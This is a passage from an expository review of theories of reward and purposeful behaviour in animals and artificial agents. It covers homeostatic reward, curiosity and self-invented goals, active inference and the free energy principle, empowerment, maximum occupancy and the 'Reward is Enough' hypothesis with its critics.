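The rule accounts for some behaviour that Hull's theory had trouble explaining. If a cue regularly precedes an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, animals learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. In one experiment, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had no drive to reduce when the cue appeared, but a learner that looks ahead can discover that warming up early keeps its temperature closer to normal later.

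Another old difficulty is that food delivered straight into a vein reduces hunger but isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it estimates from taste and smell how much a food will help. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. According to the 2025 review *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, the primary reward is instead the signals that arise inside the body after swallowing, and earlier signals such as taste help with learning but cannot sustain it. Both accounts hold that reward depends on bodily needs, but they disagree about when the brain computes it.

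Overeating doesn't fit the rule as easily, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food, regardless of what the animal needs. In the example, a T of 2 raises the fourth snack's reward from −1 to 1, and the animal stops eating only when its energy is 1 unit too high. The bonus reproduces overeating, but it has no basis in bodily need, which is what the theory was meant to explain reward by.

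The theory avoids the circular claim that animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, because a scientist can measure body temperature without knowing what the animal will do. Yet the same measurements are compatible with theories that contain no reward. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that reward is redundant in the free energy theory, in which organisms act to avoid unlikely bodily states, and in predictive homeostasis, in which deviation from a set point controls behaviour directly. They think reward has an advantage because it can attach to any action, so an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. By their account, predictive homeostasis allows only reflexes such as shivering. If they are right, reward explains flexible learning better than these two theories do, but this doesn't show that flexible learning requires reward.

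Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question whether bodily needs are quantities to maximise. They think a drive works more like a requirement to satisfy, because body chemistry has lethal limits. For example, a forager may want to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a certain level. Once the risk is below that level, reducing it further need not have any value. An animal might well have this standard of choice inside it, and the standard is more like the hiker's deadline than a running total.

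### Curiosity

A monkey will work to look out of a window, and neither food nor warmth explains why. In 2004 Barto, Singh and a colleague used the term "intrinsic reward" for rewards that make an artificial agent explore or play just for the sake of it. Singh and colleagues think evolution built such rewards into animals, as it did the reward for food, and that animals don't learn them by associating exploration with meals.

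The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. An agent with this reward seeks out things it doesn't understand and loses interest as it learns to predict them. But it can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a solution from 2007 that rewards the expected fall in error, or learning progress. If the agent's error on a puzzle falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. With static the error stays at 1, so the reward is 0. The reward would also be 0 in a dark room, where Chen's surprise-avoiding agent takes refuge.

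Chomsky objected that a drive to explore explains nothing if the only evidence for the drive is the exploring itself. A formula for learning progress is less vulnerable to this objection because it predicts in advance which tasks will hold someone's attention. Experiments that Gershman cites give this prediction some support. Adults preferred tasks on which they were improving to tasks that were too easy or too hard, and four-year-olds behaved similarly.

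### Goals people make up

A person's goals can be much more specific than "learn something". One man decided to park in every space in a supermarket car park. It's hard to believe that evolution made this rewarding, or that he associated the last few spaces with food.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning doesn't fit such cases well. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers officially use "goal" to mean maximising total reward, but also use it in the everyday sense, as in getting to the refrigerator. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, combines the two senses by defining a goal as a description of what to achieve and a function that measures progress towards it, so an agent that adopts a new goal gives itself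 a new reward function.

The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz studied how children do this. In their 2023 experiment, as Gershman describes it, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most children told to get a pencil took an easy one, while those told they could play a game to get the pencil tended to jump for a high one. In a second task, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral.

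If pencils are the reward and effort is to be avoided, jumping makes no sense. Chu and Schulz propose that the playing children had adopted a different goal and pursued it efficiently. Any behaviour is efficient for some goal, so the jumping alone is weak evidence for this. The spiral is better evidence, because it marked out an alternative task before the children moved. The children may also have heard "play" as a hint that the adult wanted something other than the obvious answer.

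Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected invented goals on a larger scale. They put adults recruited online in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, asked them to make up a single-player game with a scoring system, and got 98 usable games. They then translated each game by hand into a short program that reads a record of someone's play and outputs a score.

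A program for a throwing game, for example, checks for a sequence in which the player holds a ball, the ball flies through the air, and it comes to rest in the bin. Each such sequence earns a point. The ball's final position isn't enough to score, since the player might have carried it there. The programs can therefore express goals about how something happens as well as what results.

Writing the games as programs made it possible to count their parts. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People seem to build new goals largely from familiar parts, with a few original ones. They also used common sense about objects, as nobody proposed stacking balls, though a few games involved throwing blocks.

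Davidson and colleagues tested whether they had captured what makes a goal seem human by building a model that generates new games. The model learned to tell the real programs from randomly damaged copies, then altered and recombined programs to find ones that scored well. A hundred new participants rated games on seven qualities without knowing each game's source. Their ratings did not differ significantly between real games and generated games of the same general type. They rated generated games of types that no earlier participant had invented about 1.4 points lower for seeming human, on a five-point scale, and about a point lower for being fun and easy to understand. Raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed small differences.

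The study shows that programs with a numerical output can represent a good variety of playful goals. It is weaker evidence that people's minds represent goals this way, because the instructions required a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues answer that any goal can be scored, for example by giving a point for achieving it, but they admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

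### What counts as a reward

Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, examined whether a goal can turn a meaningless event into a reward. Their participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, participants first saw two abstract patterns, labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal pattern.

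People could learn from the patterns, but not as well as from points. The 54 participants in the first experiment learned less well as the number of different pairs of patterns in a round rose from one to four, although they recognised the goal pattern equally well however many pairs there were. Molinaro and Collins conclude that holding a goal in mind uses up working memory, the short-term store that people also need for learning.

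A second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number of patterns the same but varied how easy they were to summarise. In some rounds one feature, such as a filled-in shape, identified every goal pattern. In others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better when one feature was enough, which suggests that they replaced a list of goals with a simple rule.

Here the goal comes first and determines what counts as a reward, which reverses the usual order. But reward is still part of the explanation. In the researchers' model, working memory compares the outcome with the goal and produces a reward, which then drives ordinary reinforcement learning. A sceptic might add that participants merely learned from the pattern that they were right, and that they had long found being right rewarding. Either way, the pattern on the screen had no value until somebody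 labelled it, so participants had to compute the reward themselves.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

An agent that can choose its own reward function needs a way to choose well. If it picks whichever goal promises the most reward, it could choose the easiest one and repeat it forever, or define everything as rewarding and do nothing. Gershman proposes that agents choose goals with a "subjective function", which scores possible goals using the agent's own state, including its current expectations.

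Gershman's main example scores a goal by the prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing it. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it is at the goal and 0 otherwise. V is the true value, and V̂ is its estimate. The score U is the expected discounted total of the temporal-difference errors, δ₀ at the first step, δ₁ at the next and so on:

U = average of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Written out, the first two terms are

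δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V̂₂ − γV̂₁

The first line adds γV̂₁ and the second subtracts it. The third line will subtract the γ²V̂₂ that the second adds, and so on. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because its middle collapses, as in the example of the animal that nearly starved. Only the rewards and the very first estimate remain. The rewards, discounted and averaged, are the true value, so

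U = V − V̂

The result requires the estimates to stay bounded, so that the last leftover term shrinks to zero, and to stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose someone is choosing how many balls to juggle. Two balls have a true value of 0.9, and the juggler knows it, so U is 0. With seven balls, the true value and the estimate are both 0, so U is also 0. With three balls, the true value is 0.6 but the juggler expects only 0.2, so U is 0.4. The juggler should practise with three balls until the estimate catches up, then switch to something else. An agent can't keep U high by declaring every situation rewarding, because U falls to 0 once the agent expects that reward. Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ at the start is fixed, so maximising U is the same as maximising V. Using U therefore changes only how the agent chooses between goals.

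An agent that had learned everything would have no preferences under this rule, so Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, with α between 0 and 1. When the estimates are perfect, this becomes αV, and the agent prefers whatever is most valuable.

The rule is difficult to use because calculating U requires knowing the true value of practising with three balls, and a juggler who knew that would already have corrected the estimate. The agent must somehow predict that it is too pessimistic about a goal without knowing by how much. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

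The idea fits several findings in psychology. People often prefer a salary that rises to one that falls, even when the rising one pays less in total. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid testing, as the idea predicts if their estimates of future reward are too high and the test can only disappoint them. Pigeons prefer an option that gives a reward half as often but has lights that signal the result. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons' estimates are too low. This explanation has some independent support, because the preference appears mainly when the reward is long delayed and harder to estimate. But since the theory explains avoiding information by optimism and seeking it by pessimism, it needs a separate measure of which one is present.

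With a subjective function, the agent's goals change, but the rule for scoring them stays fixed, and nothing in the theory has the agent choose that rule.

### The regress

Hamidi and Deacon turn this problem into a general objection. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Homeostatic theories derive it from set points, but the set points also need explaining, and these theories attribute them to evolution. Adding curiosity only replaces one objective chosen by an engineer with another. Each theory explains one standard by an earlier one, going back to natural selection.

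In their view, natural selection is a poor final explanation for an animal's goals. It has no goals itself, so the animal's goals can't have originated as its own. It also works only on things that already survive and copy themselves, so it presupposes the kind of system whose standards need explaining.

Gershman answers that tracing all biological intelligence to natural selection may be reasonable but reveals little about how intelligence works. An engineer can explain how a thermostat controls a room's temperature without knowing who set it to 20 degrees. Dennett's argument about selection suggests another reply. A regress is a problem only if each standard needs another standard behind it, and natural selection doesn't evaluate anything. Some organisms leave more descendants than others, and their reward systems become more common. The chain of rewards can end there because nothing has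 to compute reproduction as a reward.

An agent's rewards can come from a caregiver as well as from evolution. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner whose caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached a green square. Each move forward carried a small penalty. When the caregiver left halfway through, an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, since only the penalty remained. A second learner had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicted them. It rewarded itself with those predictions and kept reaching the square as well as before. It could also use them to learn in rooms with more obstacles than it had met while the caregiver was present.

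The ordinary learner forgot how to reach the square because it kept learning after the caregiver left and the reward stopped. If its learning had stopped too, its old policy would have kept taking it there. Internal reward is therefore most useful to a learner that must keep adapting alone, but it can also mislead the learner. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose while it reached the square less often, and it sometimes moved in loops that the faulty model scored highly. Their learner is rewarded by the caregiver's approval from the start, so upbringing gives it a new source of reward but still depends on one it already had.

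These replies deal with how an animal's rewards work and how it came to have them. Hamidi and Deacon also ask what makes a standard the agent's own, and look for the answer in chemistry. They describe two processes that would each stop if left alone. One produces catalysts that speed up each other's formation, and the other assembles molecules into a container. If the catalysts also produce the material for the container, and the container keeps the catalysts together, each process maintains the conditions for the other, and the whole system can repair itself after damage. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting whether or not anyone observes it, and no designer had to decide that persisting was good.

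They concede that they haven't shown how to get from a self-repairing container to a brain, and that a theory of human agency would need much more. But if agency does begin with such a container, it doesn't begin with a reward. The container either closes up again or falls apart, and nothing in it computes a number or chooses an action to increase that number.

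## Theories of agency without reward, 2005 to 2026

Some theories try to explain the purposeful behaviour of animals and robots without a reward to maximise. The broadest is the free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. Two others, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle, describe agents that try to keep many future options open.

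The free energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing can survive in only a few of the states it might be in. A fish has to stay in water, so a living fish mostly has the sensations that are normal for a fish. In information theory, the surprise of an observation is a measure of how unusual it is, not a feeling, and equals minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, an observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits.

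An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But if it has a model of how the world causes its sensations, it can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations, or by acting so that its sensations fit its beliefs, as when someone who expects to be warm feels a draught and closes the window. Friston calls this account of perception and action active inference.

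### A car that expects to reach the top

In the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning, a car has to park on a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel solved the problem with a simulated agent that received no reward.

They first built a training environment with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place by a workable route. With the engine off, they pushed the car away in each of 16 trials and let the agent sense how it returned. They then removed the extra forces and switched on the engine. The agent still expected to move as it had in training, and used the engine to cancel any difference between its predicted and sensed movement. The car backed up the far slope, climbed the hill and stayed there, even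 when a simulated wind pushed it.

The agent never calculated a value or searched for a policy. But the researchers had chosen the destination, worked out which forces would lead there, and given the agent the correct form of the equations of motion. They acknowledge the objection that they had done all the hard work, but answer that the desired states were in their minds, not the agent's, and that in nature there are no desired states, only the states that a kind of animal tends to occupy.

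The experiment therefore shows that an agent can carry out an indirect plan without reward once someone has supplied the right expectations. It doesn't explain how an agent would acquire useful expectations by itself. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* later treats the same problem and gives the agent a cost function, which is much like a reward with the sign reversed, although the agent still doesn't learn values.

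### Risk and ambiguity

The car had learned a single way of moving. To choose between plans, an agent has to compare futures it hasn't observed yet. Later versions of active inference score each plan by its expected free energy, G, and the agent prefers the plan with the lowest score:

G = risk + ambiguity

The agent's preferences are represented as a prior belief, C, about what it will observe. An agent that prefers food gives a high probability to observing food. Q is what the agent predicts it would observe under a given plan. Risk is the distance between Q and C, calculated as the sum over all observations of Q × log(Q/C). Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the true state of the world.

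Suppose a fox can search a wood or a field. In the wood, it finds food three times in four, purely by chance. The field is equally likely to be rich, in which case the fox always finds food, or barren, in which case it never does. The fox's prior belief is that it will find food with probability 3/4.

The wood has no risk, because the fox's prediction matches its preference exactly. But nothing the fox could know about the wood would tell it whether the next search will succeed, which gives an ambiguity of 0.81 bits. The field has no ambiguity, because its true state settles what the fox will find. Its risk is

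½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21

The fox goes to the field, although it is less likely to find food there. If its prior belief instead gives food a probability of 0.99, it chooses the wood.

| Preferred probability of food | Place | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Wood | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | Field | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | Wood | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
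| 0.99 | Field | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |

Risk also differs from reward because the fox is trying to match a distribution of observations, so it can have too much food as well as too little. For the fox that prefers food with a probability of 0.75, a place where food is certain has a risk of 0.42, which is worse than the wood's risk of 0.

### Rewriting a reward as a belief

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give a rule for turning a reward R into a prior preference:

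C is proportional to exp(βR), so log C = βR − a constant

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding outcomes. If food has a reward of 1 and no food a reward of 0, a β of 1.10 makes the preferred odds of food 3 to 1, and a β of 4.60 makes them 99 to 1. The two foxes in the table have the same reward and differ only in having these two values of β.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the standard form of active inference maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead. It can fail to do so over longer periods because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose one door leads at random to a red room or a blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever in the red room or the right lever in the blue room. A second door always gives a reward of 0.7. An agent that has to choose its lever in advance expects 0.5 from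 the first door, so it takes the second. If it could see the room before choosing a lever, it would expect 1 from the first door and take that instead.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that a newer, recursive form of active inference, which plans in this second way, maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Among plans that tie on reward, it chooses those that leave more futures open and produce more informative observations. The proofs assume that the agent already knows the rewards and the effects of its actions, and that it works out its situation exactly.

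The conversion also works in reverse, since the logarithm of any prior preference can serve as a reward. The preferences in active inference are therefore a translation of reward. Friston and Parr (2026) more or less accept this in *The phantastic organ*, a restatement of the theory. They call the definitions of preference and reward circular, because one can either say that reward motivates behaviour or define reward as whatever the most plausible behaviour would achieve.

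The ambiguity term is harder to translate, because it depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens. A fox that cared only about meals would also seek information it could use later. Over four days, it would expect 3.125 meals from trying the field first and switching to the wood if the field was barren, compared with 3 from always searching the wood. But with only one day, it would go to the wood, while the first fox in the table would still go to the field.

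Reinforcement learning researchers can produce similar behaviour by adding a reward for curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues consider such additions ad hoc, and see an advantage in active inference deriving exploration from the same formula as everything else. In 2021, however, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed that expected free energy is not simply free energy applied to the future, and that the quantity they considered the natural extension discourages exploration. If they are right, the drive to seek information doesn't follow from minimising free energy, and the theory has to assume it much as reinforcement learning does.

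### The dark room

Chen raised an old objection to the free energy principle, that an agent avoiding surprise might do best to sit in a dark room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1024 and each of eight street scenes a probability of about 1/8. Even though darkness never varies, its surprise is 10 bits at every moment, compared with about 3 bits in the street, so the animal should leave the room. An animal that evolved in caves would have a different model and could stay.

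Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this reply makes the principle true by definition, because if the model can contain any expectations, every behaviour minimises surprise under some model. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which the animals that exist are the ones that were fit enough to exist. Clark, the philosopher, thinks the principle reveals something that very different forms of life have in common, but questions how much of the human mind it can explain directly.

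The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the dark-room objection, noting that people ride rollercoasters and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error in the long term leads an agent to act curiously and so to leave the dark room. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark described goals as predictions that a person holds with great confidence. Some of these, such as predictions about the state of the body, are innate, and others come from habit or from parents and peers.

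In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance, and doubt that anyone would want to stay. Defenders of the predictive brain theory could add predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes, but to choose those predictions they would first have to know what the person wants. Nor does long-term curiosity explain why people replay a favourite song when they have nothing left to learn from it. Sun and Firestone compare the theory to behaviourism, which needed a new self-reinforcer for each behaviour it couldn't otherwise explain.

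They also raise a problem about pessimism. Someone going out for the evening may predict that they will drink too much. If people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink even more, and friends who have heard the prediction should encourage it. But the person may instead bring less cash or ask the friends to keep watch.

Expected free energy can handle this case because it keeps Q and C separate. The drinker's forecast, Q, gives drunkenness a high probability, and the preference, C, gives it a low one. But C then does exactly what a desire does, so calling it a belief seems to add little. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that without preferences, an agent that minimises free energy ends up only with an accurate model of its world. Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and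 Behavior* under the same title, thinks the dark-room objection misses its target. But Lundh doubts that values reduce to beliefs and finds it hard to accept that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely.

### Dopamine as confidence

If the brain doesn't maximise reward, dopamine needs another explanation. Friston proposes that it signals precision, or how confident the brain is in a prediction. When Friston and colleagues reduced the precision of the mountain car's expectations, the car at first rocked back and forth cautiously before climbing. At lower precision it repeated the same movements at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped working against gravity. They compared this to the difficulty people with Parkinson's disease have in moving when they lose dopamine.

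In the current version, dopamine signals confidence in a plan. Friston and Parr argue that an unexpected reward makes an animal more confident that its plan is working, and a disappointment makes it less confident. Dopamine should therefore rise and fall much as it would if it signalled reward prediction errors. The two accounts differ on cues that bring no reward but help an animal decide what to do. If dopamine signals confidence, these cues should also trigger its release. Friston and Parr say existing findings are compatible with this prediction.

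They also point out that medication for Parkinson's disease improves movement before the patient has learned anything. This counts against the idea that dopamine is only a teaching signal, but it doesn't favour the confidence account over others in which dopamine also affects behaviour directly, such as Berridge and Robinson's account of wanting. Confidence in plans is also a less obvious explanation for why the rats' dopamine responded to neutral sounds in an unexpected order, since the rats had nothing to decide.

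### Keeping options open

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which describes how much an agent can influence its own future. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives the standard definition over k steps:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; observation after k steps)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the agent's actions provide about what it will observe. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

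Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. From the centre it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the middle of an edge it is 2 bits, and in a corner 1.58. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore moves to the centre, even though there is no reward there. If the floor in the centre were so slippery that every action led to a random square, empowerment there would be 0, because the agent's choice would not affect where it ended up. Empowerment is high where an agent has many options with reliable results. A preference for such options may explain why people like to have money even when they have no particular plans.

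The result depends on what counts as a different outcome. If one corner has a lamp that the agent can switch to any of three other colours, the agent can bring about six outcomes there, and its empowerment rises to 2.58 bits. The agent then goes to the corner if the designer included the lamp in the description of the world, and to the centre otherwise.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, have a related concern and propose measuring an agent's control over its own knowledge instead. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a fortress designed for a forest is little help in a desert, but knowing how to build is useful in both. Their agent still maximises a reward, because they give it the new measure as an "intrinsic reward". Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, similarly defines agency by curiosity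 and empowerment, then compares systems by converting their objectives into rewards.

An agent that seeks empowerment may never use the options it has gained. The maximum occupancy principle, which Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by making the use of options the goal. An agent tries to vary its actions and states as much as it can, with variety measured by entropy, or average surprise. An agent that chooses among four moves with equal probability adds 2 bits of entropy per step, but adds none once it is dead.

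On this theory, food is valuable because it lets the agent keep moving. Suppose a mouse has enough energy for five more steps and a discount factor of 0.9. If it wanders freely until it starves, its total is 8.2 bits. If it spends four steps on the only path to an endless supply of food, it adds nothing during those steps but can then wander forever, for a total of 13.1 bits. So the mouse should go to the food, even though eating earns no reward. In the researchers' simulations, the same principle produced behaviour that resembled dancing and hide-and-seek.

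Empowerment and occupancy can assign different values to the same action. If a button lights one of eight lamps at random, pressing it gives the agent no control over which lamp lights, so it adds nothing to empowerment. But a version of occupancy that counts the variety of outcomes assigns each press 3 bits. The two theories therefore make different predictions about what agents seek, and an experiment could in principle show which one better describes an animal.

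Whether either theory is a rival to reward maximisation depends on how broadly we define reward. The mouse's total is a discounted sum over time, calculated like a return, and an agent could treat its empowerment in each situation as an internal reward. But in the occupancy theory, the amount an action adds depends on how likely the agent was to choose it, so a designer couldn't set that amount in advance, as they could set the reward of 2 for picking up a can. If a reward can depend on the agent's own policy or beliefs, all of these theories can be written as theories of internal reward, but if it has to be a fixed function of what happens in the world, occupancy and the information-seeking part of active inference don't count as reward.

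## The hypothesis that reward is enough, and its critics, 2021 to 2025

While some theorists were trying to explain purposeful behaviour without reward, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in 2021 that reward could explain nearly all of it. The four reinforcement learning researchers were working at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their paper, *Reward is Enough*, is the source of the sufficiency claim.

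"Reward is enough" argues that the natural world is so complex that an agent needs many sophisticated abilities to succeed in it, and that reward measures success. It concludes that anything that maximises reward in such a world must have those abilities, even if nobody designed or rewarded them separately.

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness would have to tell dirty dishes from clean ones, follow conversations well enough to predict a mess, and persuade young children to make less mess.

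Silver and colleagues argue that even a trivial reward might be enough to produce intelligence. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects could begin by learning to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand the tides, use vehicles, get people to help, and perhaps start a pebble-collecting company. They infer that many different rewards could lead to similar abilities, so engineers may not need to find a special reward for intelligence.

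The main practical example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It discovered new openings, learned how local battles affect each other, and played safe when it was ahead. The same method then worked for chess and its Japanese relative, shogi.

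### Understanding intelligence and building it

"Reward is enough"'s central hypothesis is that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The hypothesis concerns what abilities are for and leaves open how an agent gets them. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn, so it needs innate knowledge. Silver and colleagues accept this, and say that evolution supplies such knowledge in animals and designers can supply it in machines.

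*Reward is enough* also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would become generally intelligent in practice. The paper doesn't guarantee that the agent would learn in any reasonable amount of time, and it acknowledges that someone could construct environments in which the agent would fail. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

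The hypothesis concerns agents that maximise reward, and real agents may fall far short of that. Silver and colleagues remark that a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. But a squirrel that got as much food as physically possible would presumably build one. Silver and colleagues allow for this gap by assuming that every agent has limited memory and computing power, so a squirrel may be doing the best its brain can do. In that case, differences in brains and bodies, not in reward, explain why people build harvesters and squirrels don't, since both get hungry.

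Glukhov describes a similar problem with evolution, which the 2021 paper treats as the maximisation of reproductive success. By total mass, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth, with bacteria a distant second. Living things can therefore do very well in a rich environment without language or planning. A defender can reply that plants are far from the maximum. That may be true, but then the argument is about an ideal agent, and its implications for the imperfect agents that evolution and engineers produce are less clear.

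### Why not prediction or imitation?

Silver and colleagues considered several other principles and thought that none was enough by itself. A system that only predicts its observations may understand a great deal, but it has no basis for choosing one action over another. They expected a system that imitates people to be limited to what people already do, a claim that has since been tested with language models. They had the same doubt about learning from any fixed dataset, because it will rarely include the exact problem an agent faces, whereas an agent that can act can try something and see what happens.

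"Reward is enough" regards evolution as one case of reward maximisation. Evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward explains how that brain develops into an adult's. But an artificial agent could have goals other than reproduction, and needn't pursue them by mutation. The paper rejects the free energy principle because the principle doesn't provide an intelligence that someone could direct towards many different goals, such as checkmating an opponent.

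This last objection is weak, because active inference can express a reward as a prior preference. The objection to prediction is stronger, but it applies an uneven standard. A predictor needs a goal before it can act intelligently, and a reward maximiser usually needs a predictive model before it can get much reward, as Sutton told AIhub. Silver and colleagues credit reward for the model because the agent builds it to get reward. If an engineer built an excellent predictor and then gave it a simple goal, it would be just as reasonable to credit prediction with most of the intelligence.

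### Could the hypothesis be false?

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis would be empty if it said only that intelligent behaviour maximises some reward, since even a stone does that, but they say their claim is much stronger. An engineer could get grammatical sentences by rewarding them directly, but they expect language to appear even when the reward is for something else, such as food, because an agent that can negotiate for food will get more of it. The pebble collector, whose reward depends only on pebbles, illustrates this stronger claim.

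Roitblat considers the argument made by Silver and colleagues circular. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, his complaint is that they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that ability by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares them to a character in a Molière play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

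Sutton came close to conceding this when he told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". This isn't necessarily a fault in a definition. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought we should judge such definitions by whether they are exact, simple, useful to science and reasonably close to ordinary usage, because it makes little sense to call them right or wrong. But a definition can't be evidence for itself. The part of the hypothesis that could be false is its claim that particular abilities, such as language, appear when nobody rewards them directly.

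An ability could also appear without serving reward. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who described the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular surfaces where two arches meet. Artists decorated them, but the surfaces exist only because the architect chose arches. Some mental abilities may similarly be by-products of others. If so, not every ability serves reward, though an agent that learned from reward might still acquire the by-products.

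### What AlphaZero was given

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the alternatives in evolution, and the designers supply them in artificial intelligence.

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way to represent the board, a list of possible moves and a method of searching through them. It did not have to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and it could not try actions outside the list, such as piling up the stones. Roitblat doubts that it could learn Monopoly. Skinner's experiments had similar hidden help, because pigeons will peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward.

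Glukhov makes a similar point about environments. In some simulations of financial markets, traders with almost no intelligence produce realistic overall patterns, apparently because the rules of the market largely determine those patterns.

Roitblat reads Silver and colleagues as claiming that learning starts from a blank slate. Some of the same researchers had said this about AlphaZero in an earlier paper, but "Reward is enough" explicitly allows innate knowledge. It also counts an agent's body as part of its environment, so it doesn't predict that a mouse would learn to fly if rewarded for it. Selection can also produce new behaviour from existing parts. For example, every move that AlphaZero played was available to it from the start, but some of the sequences were new to human players.

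According to TNW's *DeepMind* (2022), a later DeepMind program called MuZero mastered several games without being told their rules. It still used a search method that people had designed.

This objection barely affects the hypothesis about understanding intelligence, which leaves open where an agent's knowledge comes from, but it weakens AlphaZero as evidence for the conjecture about learning. AlphaZero shows that reward can produce a superb player once people have turned the game into a search problem. In the natural world, a generally intelligent agent would have to work out for itself how to represent its problems, and Roitblat doubts that an agent can learn to do this from reward.

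### Behaviourism and economic man

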